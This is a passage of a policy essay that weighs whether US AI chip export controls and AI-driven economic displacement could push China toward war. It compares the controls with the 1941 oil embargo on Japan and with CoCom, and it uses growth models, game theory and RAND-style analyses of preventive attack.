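Chip controls also do not deplete China's stock of AI chips as quickly as the embargo depleted Japan's oil. Without imports, Japan's oil would have lasted one to two years in peacetime. If AI chips lasted five years and a country had equal numbers of each age, it would still have 80 percent of them after a year without new ones. Chinese generals therefore cannot calculate, as Japan's admirals could, the month after which their forces will be unable to fight.

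The restrictions on chip-making equipment are a closer match to 1941. Withholding it slows China's efforts to replace foreign chips with its own, much as the loss of foreign equipment held back Japan's production of synthetic oil. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on this equipment were crucial to keeping America's technological lead (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026)).

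But China already had a large chip industry. By August 2026 Chinese chips were taking over the domestic market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The day after the November rule came out, shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, a Chinese chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 percent, while shares in two Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Z.AI, each fell more than 6 percent. Investors apparently thought the rule would hurt companies that use AI chips and help a company that makes them.

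It is hard to imagine Japan refusing American oil in 1941. Beijing's refusal of the H200s suggests that it doesn't regard its chip shortage as an emergency. It may also be preparing for a worse shortage, since buying American chips now would leave Chinese companies more exposed if Washington stopped the sales later.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry faster. Amodei argued in January that selling the chips would boost that industry. Both men have money at stake, since Huang sells chips and Amodei's company competes with Chinese AI developers. Huang's prediction is hard to test because Beijing has been promoting domestic chips even while American ones were available.

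A warship can sail without the newest AI chips but not without oil, and most weapons use older kinds of chip that China can make. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, hoped that export controls would "even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities". That loss of relative strength would be gradual, which by Powell's rule makes it much less likely to lead to war than a sudden one.

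Chips are also easier to smuggle than oil, which has to travel in tankers. On 3 December 2026 Huang admitted to a Senate committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a supply chain in which the diversion happens several sales after Nvidia's own (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*).

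Japan had few ways to hurt the American economy in return, though Barnhart's interviewer at ChinaTalk recalls that the American army once worried because it made its parachutes from Japanese silk. China, by contrast, produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony, so Beijing can respond without using force. The United States is also vulnerable as a result, since a country that cannot obtain the metals for its weapons is closer to strangulation than one whose software companies must use slower chips. Trump says the United States will have everything it needs in ten months. If he is right, China will lose its best means of discouraging further chip restrictions well before it can match Nvidia.

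The American demands also differ. In 1941 the United States would have resumed oil sales if Japan had given up conquests that its army considered essential. The chip controls are meant to preserve an American lead, so China is not being asked to give up territory in exchange for chips, and no concession it could offer would reliably end the controls.

The period from 1938 to 1940 may be a better parallel than the 1941 embargo. In those years the United States restricted one product after another but kept selling Japan most of its oil. The ChinaTalk interviewer compares Washington's arguments about which grade of petrol to sell Japan with recent ones about how advanced a chip to sell Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The early restrictions did not lead Japan to attack the United States, but they strengthened the case for seizing resources to the south. By this comparison, the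 dangerous step would be a sudden move from selective limits to a nearly complete cut-off.

### Would a war over Taiwan bring chips or destroy them?

Japan's planners thought they could replace American oil by capturing the Dutch fields. The nearest equivalent for China would be the factories of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's H200. When Copeland wrote, China relied on Taiwan for more than 90 percent of its high-tech chips. He cited a prominent Chinese economist who, in June of that year, had said China should invade and take the factories if Washington imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

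But a chip factory is much harder to use after a conquest than an oil well. It needs machines from the Dutch company ASML, equipment and chemicals from Japan, American design software and thousands of specialised engineers. American officials have already negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments to limit servicing of such machines in China. An invader could expect to lose all this support immediately, even if the factories survived. Copeland himself warned that an attack might destroy the factories by accident and would endanger China's trade with the West.

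So a war over Taiwan would probably leave China with fewer chips than it has under the controls. If China's aim were to recover the lost supply, it would have a reason to avoid war.

But a government that feared a rival's growing lead might see a motive for preventive war, because a war that ended Taiwan's chip production could hurt the rival more. Suppose the United States adds 100 units of computing a year, 90 of them from Taiwan, while China adds 20, with 4 from Taiwan. Without Taiwan's production, the United States would add 10 units a year and China 16.

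Even so, the gain would be doubtful. The Americans would keep all the chips they already had, and their companies would build factories elsewhere, as TSMC is already doing in Arizona. China would have to weigh a temporary improvement in its relative position against sanctions and a possible war with a nuclear power. Its gain would shrink as other countries made advanced chips in larger numbers.

China's claim to Taiwan also has little to do with chips, since it dates from long before the island made any. At the Shenzhen summit Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan, but the official Chinese account did not mention chip controls. If China did attack, it would be very hard to separate the economic motive from the national one, just as it is still hard to separate Japan's need for oil from its desire for an empire.

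In 2022, Copeland advised assuring Beijing that it would keep receiving Taiwanese chips, though not the Dutch machines for making them. The United States instead restricted both the machines and the chips, including the advanced Nvidia chips that TSMC makes. Four years later, China has not invaded Taiwan. Copeland could reply that many ordinary Taiwanese chips still reach China, and that he had always expected the fear of sanctions to restrain Chinese leaders.

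### If computing limits the whole economy

So far the comparison has treated AI chips as the product of one important industry. Oil wasn't vital either when people bought it mainly for lamps. It became a matter of survival after navies switched from coal to oil, and computing could become similarly important if AI did much of a country's work.

Suppose that losing 1 percent of a country's computing reduces its output by 0.05 percent. Losing half of its computing would then cost it about 3 percent of output, which is a bad recession. If AI did so much of the work that losing 1 percent of computing reduced output by 0.5 percent, losing half would cost 29 percent. At 0.8 percent, it would cost 43 percent. Restrictions that were tolerable when the United States imposed them could therefore become ruinous as AI did more of the work, even if they were never tightened.

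The gap could also widen every year. In the table below, two countries each start with computing power of 100. The leader's computing power doubles each year, while the follower, which has to rely on its own chips, adds 40 percent a year.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 200 | 800 | 3,200 |
| Follower | 100 | 140 | 274 | 538 |
| Follower's computing as a share of the leader's | 100% | 70% | 34% | 17% |

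The follower has more than five times as much computing as when it started, so it has not run out. But if 1 percent more computing raises output by 0.5 percent, and the two countries are otherwise alike, the leader's economy would be about 2.4 times the size of the follower's after five years. The United States took 43 years to build roughly that lead over Britain.

Like Japan's leaders, leaders who expected this would fear both falling behind and having a foreign government deliberately limit how fast they could grow, as in Monteiro and Debs's hold-up model. They would also have a reason to act before AI made their rival much stronger. Dalio's comparison is most convincing as a claim about this possible future.

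The comparison depends on computing power, rather than the work that AI still cannot do, becoming the main limit on growth. It also assumes that the lagging country's own chip industry never catches up, even though a chip shortage gives that industry every customer in the country.

### The leaky record of CoCom

Controls on technology can also weaken with time. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met in Paris to agree on which technologies members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. The lists included computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines. A related body, ChinCom, applied similar controls to China. CoCom lasted until 1994.

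*Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article comparing CoCom with the present controls, describes how American analysts found in 1987 that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers than before. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. The Soviets also obtained technology through spies, smugglers and companies in third countries.

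The Cold War controls probably had some effect. In 1978 the Pentagon official who directed them estimated that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. But the CIA soon reported that weak enforcement was letting the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. According to the article, the Soviet Union lagged mainly because its economy was bad at using and spreading the technology it acquired. China's economy is much better at this. American commentators described the restrictions on Huawei as a "lethal blow", but the company recovered and developed its own operating system.

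CoCom's lists also tended to grow, partly because officials could not separate military technology from civilian industry. Sullivan promised a "small yard" of restricted technology behind a "high fence", but American officials have since extended the controls from chips to rented computing power. In 2026 the Commerce Department also ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person, regardless of country, access to its technology. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) said there was no precedent for imposing such a requirement on the grounds the department gave.

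Wider controls are harder to enforce, because allied companies lose more business and have more reason to evade them. Evasion makes the controls less threatening to China. But each extension gives Chinese leaders more reason to believe that Washington wants to hold back their whole economy, even if much of the technology still reaches China.

The Soviet Union lived under CoCom's export controls for four decades without going to war over them, so they are another example of a peaceful cut-off. The Soviet Union had its own oil, a large sphere of influence and nuclear weapons, and had never relied on Western computers the way Japan relied on American oil. China also has nuclear weapons, but it trades far more with the countries restricting it than the Soviet Union did.

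The Soviet Union could bear a lag of two to five years in electronics partly because its economy did not depend on having the latest computers. If computing power doubled every year, a country with the same lag would have between 1/4 and 1/32 of its rival's computing power. It might be able to bear that too if AI remained one industry among many, but not if AI did most of the work in both economies.

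## Would leaders see economic displacement by AI as a threat to survival?

A government that expected a rival to pull far ahead through AI would need to believe several other things before it chose war. The argument that economic displacement could lead to war has five premises:

1. The gap between the two economies will be large and lasting.
2. The lagging country's leaders will recognise this in time to act.
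3. They will see it as a threat to survival, and not only to prosperity.
4. War would restore their position.
5. Nothing cheaper would.

If each of the five premises had a 60 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the chance that all five were true would be about 8 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 33 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how a chain of plausible steps can be unlikely as a whole. But leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly believed all five premises could start the same war.

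### A large and lasting gap

In Sytsma's growth model, a lead could keep growing if AI speeds up its own development or if profits from AI pay for more hardware. Some experts think the necessary technology is close. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Miles Brundage forecast that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable tasks that people do on computers.

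Karl Mueller, another contributor, does not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumes that large economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to emerge through many small steps and to reach some industries long before others. Even a superintelligence's discoveries would need testing, and the resulting products would still have to be manufactured.

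This is a good objection to the claim that a gap would open suddenly, but a gap that opens gradually can still become large. A growth advantage of 5 percent a year makes one of two equal economies 2.7 times the size of the other after 20 years. Gradual progress mainly gives the follower time to copy the leader.

### Recognising it in time

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney argues that whether China would feel threatened by American superintelligence depends on how far China lagged, since arriving a week later would hardly matter. Chinese intelligence would probably follow American progress closely, so Beijing should have time to see a lead that grew over months or years. A faster change might surprise Beijing, while a slower one might never give the Americans a dominant position.

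However, Delaney also notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Spies can report what an American laboratory has built more easily than predict how it will affect the balance of power.

Economic statistics would be a slow warning. Officials would notice a growth gap of 20 percent a year almost immediately, but they could mistake a gap of 3 percent for a temporary boom and wait several years for it to end. By the time they were sure, intervention might achieve much less, as late intervention does in Sytsma's simulations.

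Leaders could also see a threat that isn't there. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have advanced (Kreps et al.). She thinks a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Brundage fears that speed would make companies and governments careless. Both could be right, because a faster race might leave less time to misjudge a rival but make accidents more likely.

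### Survival or prosperity

Displacement might threaten a state's survival in three ways. The first is by reducing exports and tax revenue. Suppose exports provide 20 percent of a country's income, and foreign firms using AI take half of that trade over ten years. If nothing replaced it, the country would end the decade 10 percent poorer than otherwise. If its economy would have grown by 2 percent a year, it would still grow by about 1 percent. If the government had been spending 2 percent of national income on defence, it could keep the same budget by raising that share to 2.2 percent. The loss of income would be painful, but the state could still defend itself.

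A government that relied on one industry for half its revenue would be in more danger. If the industry collapsed, the government might be unable to pay its soldiers and police. Its rulers could reasonably fear that the regime would fall, but attacking a foreign competitor would not bring back the industry's customers.

The second route is dependence on a supplier that can cut off access. A country might run its banks, hospitals and power grid on AI rented from companies in the rival country. It could keep chips and downloaded models at home, but it could not stockpile a rented service the way Japan stockpiled oil, and the supplier could stop the service within minutes.

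Suppose renting AI raises a country's growth from 2 to 5 percent a year, so that in ten years its income goes from 100 to 163. If losing the service then cost it a quarter of its income, it would fall to 122, almost exactly what it would have been if the country had never rented AI. The country would still have had ten years of higher income, but it would lose that gain all at once, and its banks and hospitals would have to relearn how to work without AI.

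A government that foresees this can refuse to become dependent, which may be part of the reason Beijing has kept out American chips. Refusing makes the country less vulnerable to being cut off, but it also slows growth, so the country falls further behind.

In the third route, a rival converts its wealth into arms. This route depends on a much richer rival being able to buy a military advantage the poorer country could not resist. Otherwise, displacement alone would mostly threaten prosperity, because the second route also requires the supplier to cut off access.

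In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that a rival's growth could endanger a nuclear-armed state in the traditional sense. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. He compares it now to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid the richer one.

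The nuclear argument applies less to the second route. Pakistan has nuclear weapons, and General Kidwai still listed economic strangling among the threats that could lead it to use them. The argument also doesn't show what leaders will believe, and Mueller stresses that their expectations about AI matter more for deterrence than its real effects. Chinese leaders who saw American growth as a threat to their country's survival might be mistaken, as Japan's leaders may have been in 1941.

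### Closer to Britain or to Japan?

A country that grows richer while falling behind a rival is in a position similar to Britain's before 1914. However fast the rival grows, the country is not running out of anything it needs, so it faces no deadline like the one Japan faced as its oil stocks shrank.

Britain's decline was tolerable partly because incomes rose and partly because Britain could buy what it needed from the United States, which it increasingly regarded as friendly. If the United States had been hostile and had withheld a technology that British factories increasingly needed, higher wages would not have reassured the cabinet. Tojo's fear that Japan would become a "third-class nation" was about rank, and a government can fear losing rank even while its people prosper.

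The lagging country therefore resembles Britain as long as it can buy what the leading country makes. It becomes more like Japan if the leading country withholds something that the lagging country's army, or most of its economy, cannot work without.

### What a war could achieve

AI has physical weak points. Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, chip factories, data centres and power lines, as well as AI models and the people who work on them. Delaney thinks that computing power is now concentrated enough for sabotage to be fairly easy, and that even a well-defended frontrunner would lose time and money.

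Mazarr is much more doubtful. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no clear moment in a rival's progress when an attack would be justified.

Delay may not be worth much either. If two economies start equal and grow at 22 and 2 percent a year, the first will be 2.4 times the size of the second after five years. If an attack stopped the faster-growing country's growth for six months and did no other damage, its economy would still be 2.2 times as large. To restore equality, the slower-growing country would have to keep attacking or destroy something its rival could not rebuild. Retaliation could also leave it further behind.

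Leaders can make such attacks less attractive in advance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making America's AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. However, dispersed data centres cost more to run, so resilience uses up some of the leading country's advantage.

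### Cheaper ways to catch up

Copying a rival's AI would probably be cheaper than going to war over it. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first if they expected China to make better use of it. They would then prioritize espionage, and an attack would interrupt the research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control a technology that belonged to a private company.

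A stolen model needs chips to run on, so espionage is less useful to a country that cannot buy them. Such a country could buy AI services instead, but only while the country leading in AI was willing to sell them.

Sabotage costs much less than war and can be hard to trace. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to study whether the United States and China would resort to it. In his simplest model, both economies grow faster if the two countries cooperate than if they sabotage each other, yet each country does better by choosing sabotage. For example, suppose each country gains 10 if neither uses sabotage and 4 if both do, while a lone saboteur gains 12 and its victim 2. Each country gains 2 more by using sabotage, whatever the other does, so both use it and gain 4 instead of 10.

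Root finds that expectations of powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the problem worse. Repeating the game also makes it worse, although repetition helps players cooperate in many games. Dangers that threaten both countries, such as losing control of an AI system, could make cooperation possible. The option of sabotage weakens the case for open war, but a government that discovered sabotage might retaliate by force.

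A deal would be the least damaging option if both sides could trust it. Delaney doubts that any promise Washington made beforehand would restrain it once it was dominant. The United States could build its AI systems to refuse to help topple another government, but it might not want to limit itself that way. Mazarr proposes more openness and formal promises not to attack each other's AI projects, but concedes that promises alone would not be enough. In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look into military and commercial secrets. They want leading states and companies to agree on standards that would make military and civilian AI easier to tell apart.

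The fifth premise is hard to defend while a follower can still buy or copy most of what it needs. It becomes more plausible if the leader blocks sales, protects its secrets and refuses to negotiate, all of which are within the leader's control.

### How likely researchers think war is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action could lead to war. They judge war unlikely in absolute terms. They find that a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

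Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables they use:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well the various preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, or expect it to make excessive demands once it is stronger

The risk is greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. As Clark reads the study, AI that spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces would make an attack less likely, because the country that was behind would think it had time to catch up.

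The finding about monopolies conflicts with the comparison with Japan, in which the desperate country is the one falling behind. Powell's rule suggests a possible reason. Suppose the only state with AGI has an 80 percent chance of winning a war, and a rival's success would suddenly reduce that to 50 percent. If its leaders were patient, they would fight if they expected war to destroy less than about 23 percent of what was at stake. They would also know that AGI worked, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly might have to attack before anyone knew whether the rival's project would succeed. A rival's nuclear weapons could still make either war far too destructive to be worth fighting.

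Mazarr writes that if China's leaders thought the United States was close to superintelligence, they might expect to be subjugated economically, technologically and militarily, and great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. But he thinks uneven progress will be visible enough to calm both governments. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see AI as a gradual contest in which using it widely matters as much as having the best model, and they do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching.

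Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would have a similar fear, expecting to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. He gives a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would give way. The chance of all three happening is about 25 percent.

That 25 percent is not a probability of war. The same figures give about a 17 percent chance that China would attack and the United States would refuse to give way, and some of those attacks would be cyberattacks that never led to open fighting. Burdette and Demelash may therefore disagree with him less than they first appear to.

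Delaney counts China as disempowered if the Communist Party falls or if the country stops being a great power, so his definition could include a loss of rank that the regime survives. His analysis also concerns domination by a state with superintelligence, so it gives little support to the idea that lost markets alone would provoke an attack.

### Both fears in both countries

Leading and lagging states can each fear being outgrown and being cut off.

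| | Lagging state | Leading state |
|---|---|---|
| Being outgrown | The leader's advantage may keep growing, so waiting makes a later war harder to win | The follower may copy the technology or steal it, which would end the lead |
| Being cut off | The leader may withhold chips, AI services or the machines for making chips | The follower may withhold minerals, or a war may stop supplies from Taiwan |

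Washington and Beijing can both fear being outgrown at the same time, because neither knows how long a lead in AI will last, whereas in Fearon's model everyone knows which state is declining. Washington might restrict exports because it expects China to catch up, while Beijing plans for the American lead to grow, though these forecasts cannot both be right.

Being cut off is the more immediate danger for the lagging state, since the leader could do it at any time. The leader has the stronger position but more to lose from a sudden breakthrough by its rival, which fits the finding about monopolies. If the leader responds with export controls, the lagging state has a reason to withhold minerals, and each country then fears both being cut off and a breakthrough by the other.

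### What American and Chinese leaders have said

The US and Chinese governments have treated AI partly as a trade issue and partly as a shared danger. Their negotiators discussed it during economic and trade talks before President Xi met President Trump in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

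The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, explained the aims of the AI dialogue with China in November. The two countries expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, to keep the technology subject to human judgement and to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He said they should have no illusions about their differences (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). On trade, he said Washington wanted to reduce risks without severing ties, and mentioned plans for each country to lower tariffs on $30 billion of the other's non-sensitive goods (UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*).

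According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen later that month that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also said the United States was proud to lead the world in superintelligence and opposed any global regulation that would "control or stifle" it.

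The understanding on human control might reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it does not address displacement. None of the aims Bessent listed concerned the size of the American lead or China's access to chips, and Washington had tightened its chip rules only days before the summit. Trump's speech would have done little to reassure Chinese leaders who feared being left behind.

Even so, neither leader publicly described the other country's AI-driven growth as a threat to national survival. Chinese officials have accused Washington of containment and economic coercion, a complaint about being deliberately held back. Public statements are weak evidence, since Beijing might not want to reveal a weakness and Washington has reason to sound reassuring before a summit. But the two countries have also kept trading, whereas Japan and the United States had largely stopped trading by the autumn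 of 1941, although they were still negotiating.

### Two worked cases

Two hypothetical countries have equal economies and populations. In one scenario, AI raises the leader's growth to 5 percent a year, while the follower grows at 2 percent and can buy whatever the leader sells. In the other, the leader grows at 22 percent and refuses to sell the follower chips or AI services, so the follower stays at 2 percent.

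| | 3 percent gap, open trade | 20 percent gap, access denied |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's output after ten years, starting from 100 | 122 | 122 |
| Leader's output after ten years | 163 | 730 |
| Time until the leader is 2.3 times as large | 29 years | less than 5 years |
| Imposed? | No | The denial is, but not all of the leader's growth |
| Vital? | No | Only if the state comes to depend on AI to function or defend itself |
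| Faster than adaptation? | No | Probably |
| Could war undo it? | No | It might delay it |

The follower becomes 22 percent richer in both cases, so its own income cannot tell its leaders which situation they are in.

The first case is close to Britain's, although the United States took 43 years to build a lead that would take 29 here. If a country's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two economies' combined output, the follower's chance falls by about 0.7 percentage points in the first year. By Powell's rule, patient leaders would fight only if war destroyed less than about 0.7 percent of what was at stake. War would also endanger the trade that gave them cheap AI. Even a fearful government would therefore have to be very confident of an easy victory before it chose to fight.

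In the second case, the chance of winning falls by about 4.5 points in the first year, and the threshold rises sixfold to about 4 percent. That is still far below what a war between nuclear powers would probably destroy. Rapid growth alone therefore doesn't produce a war here, as long as the follower can adjust to a slightly worse position each year.

The result would be different if the declining state's leaders expected ten years of decline to take effect at once, perhaps because they thought the leading state would soon be able to disarm them. Their chance of winning would then fall from 50 to 14 percent, and they would fight if war destroyed less than about 26 percent of what was at stake. That expectation depends on the assumption about wealth and arms.

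If the leader denies the follower access to its technology, that decision also becomes a cause of the gap between them. Suppose access would have let the follower grow at 12 percent a year. Its output would have risen from 100 to 311 in ten years, but without access it reaches only 122. By then the decision costs the follower more than half of the annual income it could have had, although the leader has taken nothing the follower already had. As in the hold-up model, a country could find this intolerable even while its economy was growing.

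If the follower already relied on the leader's AI, being denied access would harm it at once. An immediate loss of 10 percent of its output would raise the first-year threshold for war from about 4 to nearly 7 percent. If its power grid or air defences also failed without the service, the loss would be economic strangulation, and a calculation based on national income would badly understate the danger.

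The follower would have good reason to seek a deal early, because the leader has less to gain from selling to it as its relative market size shrinks. The follower's market is as large as the leader's at the start, about two-fifths as large after five years, and about a sixth as large after ten.
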